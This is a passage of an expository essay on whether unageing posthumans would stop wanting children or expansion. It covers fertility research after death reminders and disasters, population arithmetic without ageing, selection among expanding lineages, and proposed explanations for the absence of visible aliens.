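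Other researchers have had mixed results. Fritsche and colleagues (2007) found that reminders of death strengthened the wish for children among both women and men in Germany. In *Self‐transcendence as a psychological parenthood motive*, such reminders strengthened the wish to outlast oneself but no other motive for parenthood, and they made some people more willing to adopt. This suggests that people want to pass on more than their genes. Mathews and Sear (2008), in *Life after death*, ran an online experiment at the London School of Economics. According to Times Higher Education, it involved 872 students, and questions about death raised the number of children that men wanted from 2.29 to 2.52. That increase is less than a third of the smallest one in Amsterdam. Livick's master's thesis, *The Proverbial Ticking Biological Clock* (2014), found no effect on the number of children people wanted.

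The wider research programme has a poor replication record. In *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, 21 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which thinking about death made Americans more defensive about their country. The average effect across 2,220 participants was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (2025), a review of up to 825 studies by Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, concludes that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's analysis of the same data, concludes more harshly that, apart from fifteen unusually strong results, the data don't rule out that all the published effects were false positives.

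A 2025 *Registered Replication Report* from 22 laboratories, with 3,447 participants, supports a more basic part of the theory, that these exercises can make people think about death. It is doubtful whether thinking about death changes what people want.

Chen and colleagues advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18. If reminders of death affect the wish for children that weakly, an experiment with 20 men in each group would detect the effect about one time in five. Wisman and Goldenberg had between 19 and 27 men in each group, so their three large increases in a row look like luck, unless the true effect on the wish for children is much larger than usual.

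Even if the experiments are taken at face value, fresh reminders of death don't explain most of the wish for children. Male students who had just been thinking about television or the dentist already wanted about two children, and female students wanted more. But these students knew they would die one day, so their answers don't show what immortals would want.

### Births after the Aceh tsunami

Wisman and Goldenberg begin their paper with reports that American hospitals expected a baby boom after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobles, Frankenberg and Thomas (2014) report in *The Effects of Mortality on Fertility* that birth records later showed no boom. They studied a much deadlier event, the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about 170,000 people in the Indonesian provinces of Aceh and North Sumatra.

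The tsunami made a good natural experiment because the shape of the coast determined where the water went. In the communities where it killed people, 29 percent of the population died, while nearby communities lost about half a percent. The researchers surveyed both kinds of community ten months before the tsunami and every year for five years afterwards.

In the communities the tsunami struck, fertility rose from 2.18 children per woman before the disaster to 2.67 between 2006 and 2009. In neighbouring communities it fell from 2.74 to 2.52, so fertility in the struck communities rose by 0.71 children per woman relative to their neighbours.

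Some of these births replaced dead children. Overall, 27 percent of the mothers had another child, but those who had lost a child were about 10 percentage points more likely to do so than mothers in the same community whose children had survived. The difference was about as large when the dead children had all been two or older, so it didn't arise simply because mothers had stopped breastfeeding and become fertile again.

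However, bereaved mothers replacing the children they had lost explained only about 13 percent of the overall increase. Much of the rest came from women who had no children before the tsunami. Their chance of having a baby, relative to mothers who had lost no children, rose by about 0.47 percentage points for each additional percent of the community that died, or nearly 14 points in a community that lost 29 percent of its people.

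Nobles and colleagues interpret this as a community rebuilding itself. Marriage may also have contributed. About a third of women of reproductive age died in the stricken communities, compared with 19 percent of men in their prime, so surviving single women would have had more potential husbands.

On either reading, people were responding to the deaths of others. The study is therefore good evidence that some people have children to replace the dead, who can include people outside their immediate family. It does not support the idea that people have children because they expect to die themselves. Unageing posthumans would have fewer deaths to respond to, but a disaster could still kill a third of a town.

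Aceh is also not typical. Lee, Batyra and colleagues (2023), in *Human fertility after a disaster*, reviewed 50 studies and found that disasters reduce births overall. Of the 24 studies of disease outbreaks, 23 reported a fall and one had mixed results. Epidemics surely remind people of death, but they also make people ill, and some of these studies concerned the Zika virus, which can damage a baby's brain before birth. Most of the increases in births followed physical disasters such as storms and floods.

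Cambodia lost about a quarter of its people under the Khmer Rouge. Nobles and colleagues describe research showing that fertility there nearly doubled between 1978 and 1980, rising above its pre-war level. Couples may have put off some of those births until the killing stopped.

### Longer lives and smaller families

Historical changes in life expectancy may be a better guide than sudden disasters, because an end to ageing would be a lasting change in how long people expected to live. Pepper and Nettle (2013), in *Death and the time of your life*, cite evidence that women have their first child earlier in populations where mortality is high. The British Psychological Society's *Why demography needs psychologists* explains that waiting lets parents gather resources for themselves and their children, but where life is short, people who wait may die childless or leave orphans.

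*Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies* (Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which reminders of mortality made people who had grown up relatively poor want children sooner, while those who had grown up relatively rich wanted to wait.

Families have also become smaller as life expectancy has risen. According to United Nations estimates, 93 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990, when women had 3.3 children on average. By 2023 child deaths had fallen to 37 per 1,000, and in 2024 women had about 2.25 children on average.

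An estimated one-fifth of this decline, or slightly less, comes from parents no longer needing to replace children who die. In 1990, 3.3 births per woman left about 3.0 children alive at age five. At the later death rate, 3.1 births would have left the same number, which is 0.2 fewer births. Births actually fell by about 1.05 per woman.

The true share may be larger. Parents who fear losing children sometimes have extra ones as insurance, and *From the Ground Up*, a review of research on past populations, links falling child mortality to parents putting more resources into fewer children. But over the same decades, girls stayed in school longer, contraception spread, families moved to cities and more women took paid work. Causation also runs the other way, since babies born close together are more likely to die. In France, births began to fall in the eighteenth century, when child mortality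 was still very high.

South Korea's low birth rate is even harder to explain by child survival. Its fertility rate was only 0.75 children per woman in 2024, although child deaths have been rare there for decades. The usual explanations are expensive housing and schooling, long working hours and late marriage. Koreans who didn't age would face the same problems, although they would have several centuries to save for a home.

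Most of this history is about whether children survive, not how long their parents live. The argument about immortality requires evidence that adults want fewer children because they expect to live longer themselves, but the evidence on this is mostly about when people have children. For women today, menopause can turn a long delay into childlessness. Unageing posthumans might have no such deadline, so some would keep putting off children and never have any, while others would have them after hundreds of years.

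### Population without ageing

Suppose that nobody ever dies and that each couple has *c* children in total. Each generation is then *c*/2 times the size of the one before. If *c* is less than 2, a population that starts at *N* approaches

*N*(1 + *c*/2 + (*c*/2)² + …) = *N*/(1 − *c*/2).

If a starting population of *N* immortals and all their descendants have one child per couple, the population never exceeds 2*N*, so 10 billion people would never become more than 20 billion. An average of 1.99 children raises the limit to 200*N*, or two trillion people. With two children, each generation adds another *N* people, so the population grows without limit. With three, each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last, so the population grows exponentially.

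Unageing people would still die in accidents. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, they will live for about 1,000 years on average. Without births, the population would halve every ln 2/0.001, or about 693, years. Ten billion people would fall to one in about 23,000 years, which is very short compared with the age of a galaxy. A society of unageing minds that lost all interest in making new ones would therefore disappear unless it became extremely good at preventing accidents. If the average life were 5,775 years, as Steven Austad estimates, the population would still halve about every 4,000 years. Stored backups could make the decline much slower.

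If one person in a thousand died each year, a population of 10 billion would need 10 million births a year to hold steady, or one child per couple every 500 years. Today, about eight billion people have about 132 million children a year. The wish for children could therefore become very faint by present standards without the population shrinking.

Even a weak desire for children could cause rapid population growth. If every couple raised one child every fifty years and 0.1 percent of people died each year, births would add 1 percent to the population annually, and the population would double about every 77 years. A couple who continued at that rate for a thousand years would have twenty children.

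In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova (2010) projected Sweden's population from its 2005 size and birth rates, supposing that people stopped ageing at 60. After a hundred years, the population would grow only from 9.1 million to 11.0 million. If some people refused the anti-ageing treatment, it could shrink.

The growth was slow partly because Swedish women were having fewer than two children each and people in the projection still died at the rate of sixty-year-olds, several in a thousand each year. The projection is good evidence against the fear that a cure for ageing would fill the world within a lifetime, but it spans only a century and doesn't cover what happens if couples keep having children in their second and third centuries of life.

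### No wish for children, and no permission to have them

A society might have no births because people don't want children or because they aren't allowed to have them. The critics predict that people will stop wanting children. Jonas was describing a limit on people who still want them, so a society that enforced such a limit would not confirm the critics' prediction.

Birth figures alone do not show whether people don't want children or are prevented from having them. China restricted many couples to one child from about 1980 and allowed all couples two from 2016. Births rose to about 18 million that year but had fallen to about 9 million by 2023, so lifting the restriction did not lead to a large, lasting increase. But people who are free to have children may also have fewer than they want. In a 14-country survey published by the United Nations Population Fund in 2025, about one in five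 adults expected not to have the number of children they wanted, and the most common obstacle was money.

For posthumans, the difference would matter most if the rules changed. People who still wanted children would start having them as soon as enforcement weakened or they moved beyond its reach, but people who had lost the wish would not. A long ban might also remove the wish, because a posthuman that could edit its motives might delete a desire the law would never let it satisfy, to stop being unhappy about it. If so, a restriction that began as temporary could end births for good.

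### Making people choose

Some philosophers think a society with a cure for ageing could fairly make people choose between long life and children. In *New Methuselahs* (2018), John K. Davis defends a policy he calls Forced Choice, under which people may extend their lives only if they limit how many children they have.

The main argument for such a policy is that a couple who live for a thousand years and keep having children take up room and resources that everyone else needs. Unlimited growth would eventually exhaust any fixed territory. The policy also leaves the decision to each person, and those who choose children would be no worse off than people are now, because they would live just as long.

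Someone dying while their neighbours stay young may take little comfort in being no worse off than people are now. The government would be withholding a treatment it could provide, and the penalty for having a child would be an early death. It would also be asking people in their twenties or thirties to decide what they will want in a thousand years, a kind of forecast people seem to make badly. Those who chose to have children could hardly change their minds once the children existed.

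The strictest version, which allows long-lived people no children at all, would also do far more than prevent overcrowding. Suppose that in each generation a share *u* of the population chooses long life and no children, and that everyone else ages normally and has two children per couple. Each generation is then only 1 − *u* times the size of the last. If nobody who chose long life ever died, their number would approach

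*uN*(1 + (1 − *u*) + (1 − *u*)² + …) = *N*.

The result would be the same whether a tenth or half of each generation chose long life, though it would take longer with a tenth. The society would end up with *N* unageing people, no children and nobody left who was allowed to have any. Accidents would then slowly reduce the population. This assumes that children are no more likely than anyone else to choose as their parents did. If children tended to share their parents' wish for a family, people could keep having children for much longer.

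A milder rule would be enough, since 10 billion unageing people would still need 10 million births a year to replace those who died. Whenever someone died, the society could allot a place for a new child, either by lottery or by letting couples take turns. Each couple could then have a child about every 500 years, and nobody would have to give up long life to become a parent. Many couples would find the wait very hard, and a rich society might be tempted to let people buy and sell their turns. But this rule would require a much smaller sacrifice than the choice Davis defends.

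Peter Singer argued in 1991 for letting the old make way for the young. If the Earth can support only so many people at once, he reasoned, doubling lifespans means that about half as many people ever get to live. He suspected that this would lower total happiness, because the extra years would be less fresh than a new person's first ones. People who think that nobody loses anything by never existing will not be persuaded. Those who agree with Singer would have a reason to create new people, and perhaps even to die to make room for them, that immortality could not remove.

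Strictly immortal minds that had lost the wish for children would need no rule on births. If they still wanted children, every birth would permanently add to the population, because no one would die. Parents would have to find more room, make each mind smaller or stop having children. A ban on births would have to bind everyone indefinitely, including any group that left for another star to have more children there.

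## Selection for expanding minds, and the absence of visible aliens

If even a small group left for another star to have more children, its descendants would eventually make up most of the population, provided they kept multiplying while everyone else's numbers stayed constant. The critics' forecast could therefore be wrong about the future even if it were right about nearly every posthuman.

Suppose that one mind in a million belongs to a lineage that grows by 0.1 percent a year, and that the rest neither grow nor shrink. The lineage catches up when 1.001ᵗ reaches about a million, so

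t = ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.001 ≈ 13,800 years.

About 2,300 years later, the lineage outnumbers the rest ten to one. If it had started as one mind in a billion, it would have needed only 6,900 more years to catch up.

Growth at this rate could not last, because nothing travels faster than light. If the lineage's frontier moves outwards at a constant speed, the volume inside it grows with the cube of time, so after t years it is growing by a fraction of about 3/t each year. That is 0.1 percent a year after 3,000 years and 0.003 percent after 100,000 years. Once the lineage had used everything within reach, its growth would have to slow to this rate, but the minds at home would still not catch up, because they aren't growing.

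### What selection would favour

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how selection would shape settlers at the edge of a wave of colonisation. "Seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Whatever values the first settlers had, the front eventually consists of those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. On average, only one seed from each colony at the very front survives to found another colony. If two survived, their descendants could give up some of this growth for more speed and pull ahead.

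Settlers like these would need to know where to land and how to avoid dust, but they would not need to be curious about the stars they passed. Selection could therefore preserve expansion and reproduction without preserving the love of discovery. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom went further. He worried that competition might favour minds that had given up art, play and other activities people value for their own sake, because these take time that a rival could use for work or copying itself.

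Curiosity would survive more easily if minds could postpone acting on it. A curious lineage could claim new territory as fast as its rivals and study it later. It would fall behind only if curiosity slowed its expansion, or if its settlers forgot over many generations why they had come.

The effect of selection depends on the number of generations. A trait that gives its owners a 1 percent advantage per generation increases their relative numbers by about 10 percent in ten generations, but by a factor of about 21,000 in a thousand. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops and so have many generations in which to evolve. Settlers who travelled very long distances in one flight would have fewer generations and might keep more of their founders' motives.

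### Could posthumans escape selection?

Ćirković expects natural selection to end with biology, but suggests that uploads might evolve by other means, such as passing on traits acquired during life. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, he and Bradbury likewise expect evolution to become more intentional.

None of this stops selection, which does not depend on genes. The growing lineage in the example could consist entirely of software, and it takes over though nobody dies or loses anything to a rival. Passing on acquired traits could even speed up selection, because a mind that came to enjoy expanding could pass that taste to every copy it made.

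A government or a binding agreement could stop this selection. Hanson (2008) thinks the motives of future settlers will depend on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups have mostly competed. An agreement would also have to last. In his earlier paper, Hanson argues that even if some event left only minds with little wish to colonise, selection would bring the wish back as long as variation was allowed. His example is imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while competing peoples in Europe continued to explore.

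Enforcement would be difficult across interstellar distances. A ship travelling at 10 percent of the speed of light with a century's start would be ten light-years ahead, and pursuers travelling at 11 percent would need a thousand years to catch it. Ćirković mentions a proposal that efficient civilisations might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. To do so, they would probably need to station machines around many stars, which would itself be a form of expansion.

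Locking in values would prevent new expansionists from appearing, but it would also preserve any who already existed. If a society fixed everyone's motives while one mind in a million still wanted to multiply, that mind's copies would want to multiply too. Stable values would prevent expansion only if no mind had this wish when they were fixed, or if they included a determination to suppress it.

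The physicist Claudius Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* (2005), offers a different reply, that expanding civilisations may lose interest later. He treats each colony as a separate civilisation, which need not share its founder's character. Let E be the number of expanding civilisations and S the number of stagnant ones. In slightly simplified notation, his model is

dE/dt = (g − e − c)E + rS + b

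dS/dt = cE − (x + r)S + b′.

Here g is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds colonies, e is its risk of extinction and c is the rate at which it stops expanding. Stagnant civilisations resume expansion at rate r and die out at rate x. The terms b and b′ stand for civilisations that arise independently.

If stagnation is permanent (r = 0), an expanding civilisation founds an average of g/(e + c) colonies before it stagnates or dies out. Suppose it founds one every 10,000 years and would last 100,000 years if it never lost interest. If it loses interest after an average of 5,000 years, it founds about 0.48 colonies, and its line of expanding descendants soon ends. If it loses interest after an average of 20,000 years, it founds about 1.67, and the line grows without limit. The galaxy could therefore contain many civilisations that once expanded, provided they usually lost interest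 soon enough.

It becomes much harder for expansion to die away if stagnant civilisations can start again. When g is greater than e, it dies away only if

c > (g − e)(x + r)/x.

The right-hand side becomes very large as x approaches zero, so stagnation has to end in extinction fairly often. If a stagnant civilisation typically takes 100,000 years to resume expansion and a million years to die out, and the other numbers stay the same, expanding civilisations would have to lose interest after only about a thousand years. Posthumans who built very durable societies would therefore make Gros's outcome less likely, unless they never changed their minds about staying at home.

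Gros allows that a few exceptional civilisations might expand for ever, but argues that the number of their colonies would grow only in proportion to time, because the colonies would not inherit the commitment to expanding. If one colony in a hundred did inherit it, a committed civilisation that founded a colony every 10,000 years would found an equally committed one every million years on average, and the number of committed civilisations would double about every 700,000 years. Gros supports his assumption by observing that human societies and their colonies have changed considerably within a few thousand years, but digital minds could copy a founder's motives far more accurately than human settlers passed on theirs.

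### Expanding without curiosity

A lineage could expand without enjoying exploration. For example, a mind with no plans for a nearby star's matter and energy might still occupy the star to keep a rival from using them.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that safety alone would make some expansion rational. A civilisation confined to one star system could lose everything in a single war, epidemic or AI failure, so it should send small automated probes to build archives and backups elsewhere. Of the six purposes he lists, only scientific observation looks like curiosity. The others are survival, preserving knowledge, preserving living things, keeping spare computing capacity and keeping options open.

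The probes might need little energy. Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. These figures exclude the energy lost during launch and any energy needed to slow the probe at its destination.

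Ivliev writes the case for backups as pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on surviving and c is now the cost of the programme. The formula assumes that the backups would work and create no new dangers. A backup that could build and defend itself might become a rival, and a fault in the original design could ruin every copy. Still, if c is as small as he thinks, even a fairly unreliable backup could be worth having.

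But safety is a reason to expand only so far. Suppose each site had a 1 percent chance of destruction in a given period, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance of losing them all would be one in 10²⁰, so an eleventh would add almost no safety. A mind that cared only about survival might settle a few widely separated systems, replace any that failed and leave the rest of the galaxy alone.

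A dying star would force even less expansion. Hand's loner moves once, to a longer-lived star, and Ćirković doubts that it would have to move at all. Fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy. He notes that the gravitational field of what remains of the star, such as a white dwarf or black hole, offers at least ten times as much. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astronomer Robin Corbet (2025) adds that some white dwarfs may keep planets warm enough for life for a long time. He also cites John Gertz's argument that migrating from a dying star is impossible, so a civilisation would have to adapt to what was left.

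### Empires and city-states

Ćirković compares two simplified models of an advanced civilisation. The "Empire-State" treats limits to growth as obstacles to overcome. It spreads from star to star, uses the resources of an ever larger region and supports more and more minds. The "City-State" treats those limits as firm and tries to make the best use of what it has. It stays in its home system, and perhaps a few nearby ones, to avoid long communication delays.

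The city-state would still watch the galaxy, as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad, and might fetch materials from other systems without settling them. It would also avoid contaminating or destroying any life on other planets by leaving them alone. Ćirković points out that NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa.

A compact civilisation might still move. Ideally, at Landauer's limit, the same energy would support a hundred times as much computation at 3 kelvin as at 300. The outer galaxy is colder because it receives less starlight, so Ćirković and Bradbury think civilisations that cared mainly about computation might move outwards until matter became too scarce. They would be travelling for efficiency, and need not want an empire or be curious about the places they passed.

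Ćirković also argues from history that colonial empires often cost more than they earned, and that small states have a longer and stronger tradition than the two dozen or so great empires. He admits this is his weakest evidence. The Greek example also counts against his argument, because Greek cities founded colonies around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Most of these became independent cities, so Greek settlement spread widely without an empire to direct it.

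The same could happen among posthumans. Slow communication gives one mind, or one closely connected society, a good reason to stay compact. But that society could still found another around a different star, and together the two could do twice as much computing. Greater efficiency might satisfy someone who wanted only a fixed amount of computation, but anyone who wanted as much as possible would still have a reason to expand.

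### What astronomers have looked for

If other civilisations arose long before ours, we can roughly test what advanced minds do by looking for signs of them in the sky. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that Hand took from Fermi, rests on how quickly they could have reached the Earth. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, without pausing between trips, could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) gives a range of 1 to 100 million years for spreading through it. The galaxy's thin disc is about 10 billion years old, and Ćirković cites an estimate that its Earth-like planets are typically 1.8 billion years older than the Earth.

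Astronomers often classify hypothetical civilisations by a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type II civilisation uses all the energy of its star, perhaps by surrounding it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and a Type III civilisation uses the energy of a galaxy. Either would have to shed waste heat, which would appear as extra infrared light.

The Ĝ survey looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that the survey found no galaxy in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight, and only a small subset in which the figure could be above 50 percent. This is good evidence that civilisations which use nearly all of a galaxy's light are rare or absent. The survey could easily have missed a civilisation that used 10 percent, or one that settled every star but used very little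 of the light.

Corbet reports that one search of stars in 2024 produced 54 candidate Dyson spheres and another produced seven. Andrew Blain questioned these candidates and doubted that Dyson spheres would be easy to detect. Searches for radio signals have a much shorter range. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that typical human transmissions could be detected from about 59 light-years away. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Ćirković adds that an efficient civilisation would waste little energy and so be harder to see. The city-states he describes could be common without any current survey having detected them.

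Even an expanding civilisation might leave gaps. In Hanson's model of the frontier, settlers who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building conspicuous structures, so isolated stars like the Sun could lie in large, quiet regions with plenty of unused resources. Hanson and others later proposed the "grabby aliens" model, which Ivliev summarises. It suggests that humans would find themselves somewhere expanding aliens had not yet reached, since aliens who took over the Earth earlier might have prevented humans from evolving. An empty neighbourhood is therefore weaker evidence about the rest of the universe than it seems.

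### Explanations based on motive and restraint

Several explanations for the absence of visible aliens resemble the critics' forecast. John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards denser and more efficient computation. Ivliev replies that a civilisation could do most of its thinking at home and still send out a few backups that needed few resources. Only a complete lack of interest in the outside world, including its dangers, would rule this out.

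According to the aestivation hypothesis, alien civilisations are dormant, waiting for a colder universe in which each unit of energy will support more computation. Critics have objected on thermodynamic grounds and because waiting has disadvantages. Stars would also keep burning during the wait, so a civilisation that wanted their energy later would have a reason to collect some before going dormant. If the hypothesis is true, we see no aliens because they are waiting patiently, and they may be extremely ambitious.

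Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution depends more on limits to growth than on motives. They argue that exponential growth usually ends when a population exhausts its resources, as people may have done on Easter Island. Fast-growing civilisations may therefore collapse, and the survivors may grow too slowly to have reached the Earth. Their growth would have to be extraordinarily slow, however, because a civilisation that doubled its number of star systems every 270 million years would occupy 100 billion of them in about 10 billion years. The argument is strongest if civilisations stop growing or collapse, or if travel is too difficult for them to reach large regions.

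Corbet's explanation comes closest to boredom. He supposes that technology reaches a plateau not very far above the present human level and that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000. Each civilisation's self-copying probes would keep finding others much like its own. He suggests that after about 100 such discoveries, another would no longer seem worth the time and the risk of the probes becoming dangerous. With probes advancing at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilisation would reach this point after about 1.85 million years, having explored 0.1 percent of the galaxy.

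The number 100 is a guess, as Corbet says, and his figures make it hard to explain why nobody has noticed any probes here. If 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 percent of the galaxy, about 100 of them would have explored any given place. He expects the explored regions to overlap, which would reduce the number of separate surveys, but even one survey of each region would include the Sun's. Civilisations might notice one another's stray radio signals and never build probes, or the probes might have left nothing conspicuous.

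The effect of boredom would also depend on how many civilisations there were. Corbet thinks that a civilisation with few or no neighbours would be strongly motivated to search for others. If so, his explanation fails in a nearly empty galaxy, where finding another civilisation would be a great event.

In 2026 Sergey Popov proposed that civilisations hand major decisions to AI, which then rejects galactic expansion as a project based on prestige or romance. Ivliev accepts that AI might have no interest in building an empire, but thinks it would still want backups. He expects it to expand through small, quiet probes, and suggests looking for them on the Moon and among the asteroids. Since nobody has found any, he concludes that no old, stable civilisation capable of sending them arose close enough to reach us. This explains the absence of visible aliens without supposing that advanced minds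 lose the wish to expand.

### Why nearly every civilisation would have to stay at home

An explanation based on motive has to apply to almost every civilisation. Suppose that 100 civilisations could have expanded visibly, and that each independently had a 90 percent chance of staying at home. The chance that all of them stayed is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. For an even chance that all of them stayed, each would need a 99.3 percent chance of staying. With Corbet's 100,000 civilisations, that figure rises to 99.9993 percent.

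These percentages are even harder to achieve because they apply to whole civilisations. A civilisation stays at home only if no group within it leaves and keeps expanding. If it contained a million groups and each had a one in a million chance of doing so, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Corbet says that perhaps the weakest link in his own argument is a similar requirement, that every civilisation must refrain from sending self-copying probes unless there are enough civilisations to bring exploration to a halt.

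The calculation assumes that civilisations stay at home independently of one another, but they might all do so for the same reason. If interstellar travel were impossible, for example, 100,000 silent civilisations would be no more surprising than one. The shared reason could also be psychological. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that every sufficiently advanced mind loses interest in expansion, and that otherwise each of 100 civilisations has a 90 percent chance of staying at home. The chance of silence is then slightly more than 20 percent, compared with 0.003 percent if the civilisations were independent.

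A shared physical obstacle is more plausible than a shared change in motivation, because every civilisation is subject to the same laws of physics, while minds could have very different origins and aims. Corbet relies on this difference when he argues that a limit on technology would apply to all civilisations, whatever their biology or society. To support a shared psychological cause, the critics would need to show that intelligence or long life changes all minds in the same direction. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not.

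### The possibility that nobody is there

If intelligent life is extremely rare, that alone would explain the silence, without any assumptions about what aliens want. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the share of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes largely from using a single best guess for each factor.

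They illustrate this with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a one in a billion chance of a civilisation at any star, and so about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make civilisations rare.

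The most uncertain of the real factors is how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent it with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. Before taking the absence of visible aliens into account, they find a 52 percent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raises these chances to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe.

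The low ends of these ranges come from treating the silence as a failure to find civilisations around a sample of 1,000 stars. The high ends come from assuming that civilisations tend to settle the galaxy permanently, in which case the absence of settlers implies that hardly any have arisen. If advanced minds lose interest in expansion, that assumption fails and the estimates should stay near the low ends. Inferring from the silence that intelligent life is rare therefore requires some assumption about motives.

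It also cannot show much about motives without an assumption about how rare intelligent life is. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance to the hypothesis that every advanced civilisation loses interest in visible expansion. Silence is certain if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, silence still has at least a 52 percent chance, since humans may be alone in the galaxy. By Bayes' rule, the silence raises the probability of the hypothesis to at most

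0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.52) ≈ 9 percent.

The result depends on how likely an empty galaxy was to begin with. Sandberg and colleagues also combined published estimates of each factor and got a 30 percent chance of being alone in the galaxy, which would raise the upper limit from 5 percent to 15. If expanding civilisations in other galaxies would also be visible, the relevant figure is the chance of being alone in the observable universe. That chance is 38 percent by the researchers' own estimates, which gives an upper limit of 12 percent, and 10 percent by the published ones, which gives 34 percent. All four results are upper limits because civilisations might be silent for other reasons, such as destroying themselves, finding travel too difficult or expanding quietly.

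The absence of visible aliens supports the hypothesis that advanced civilizations do not expand visibly. It is no evidence that advanced minds stop making discoveries or having children, because a city-state could do both for billions of years without being detectable from Earth. Its inhabitants might even be more curious than those of an empire whose frontier settlers had time only to launch the next ships.

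Finding old civilisations that had not expanded would be much better evidence of lost interest in expansion than finding no civilisations at all. If astronomers discovered ten unrelated civilisations, each millions of years old and still confined to its own star system, the rarity of civilisations could not explain why those ten had not spread. Astronomers would still have to find out whether the inhabitants had stopped wanting to leave or whether something was preventing them.
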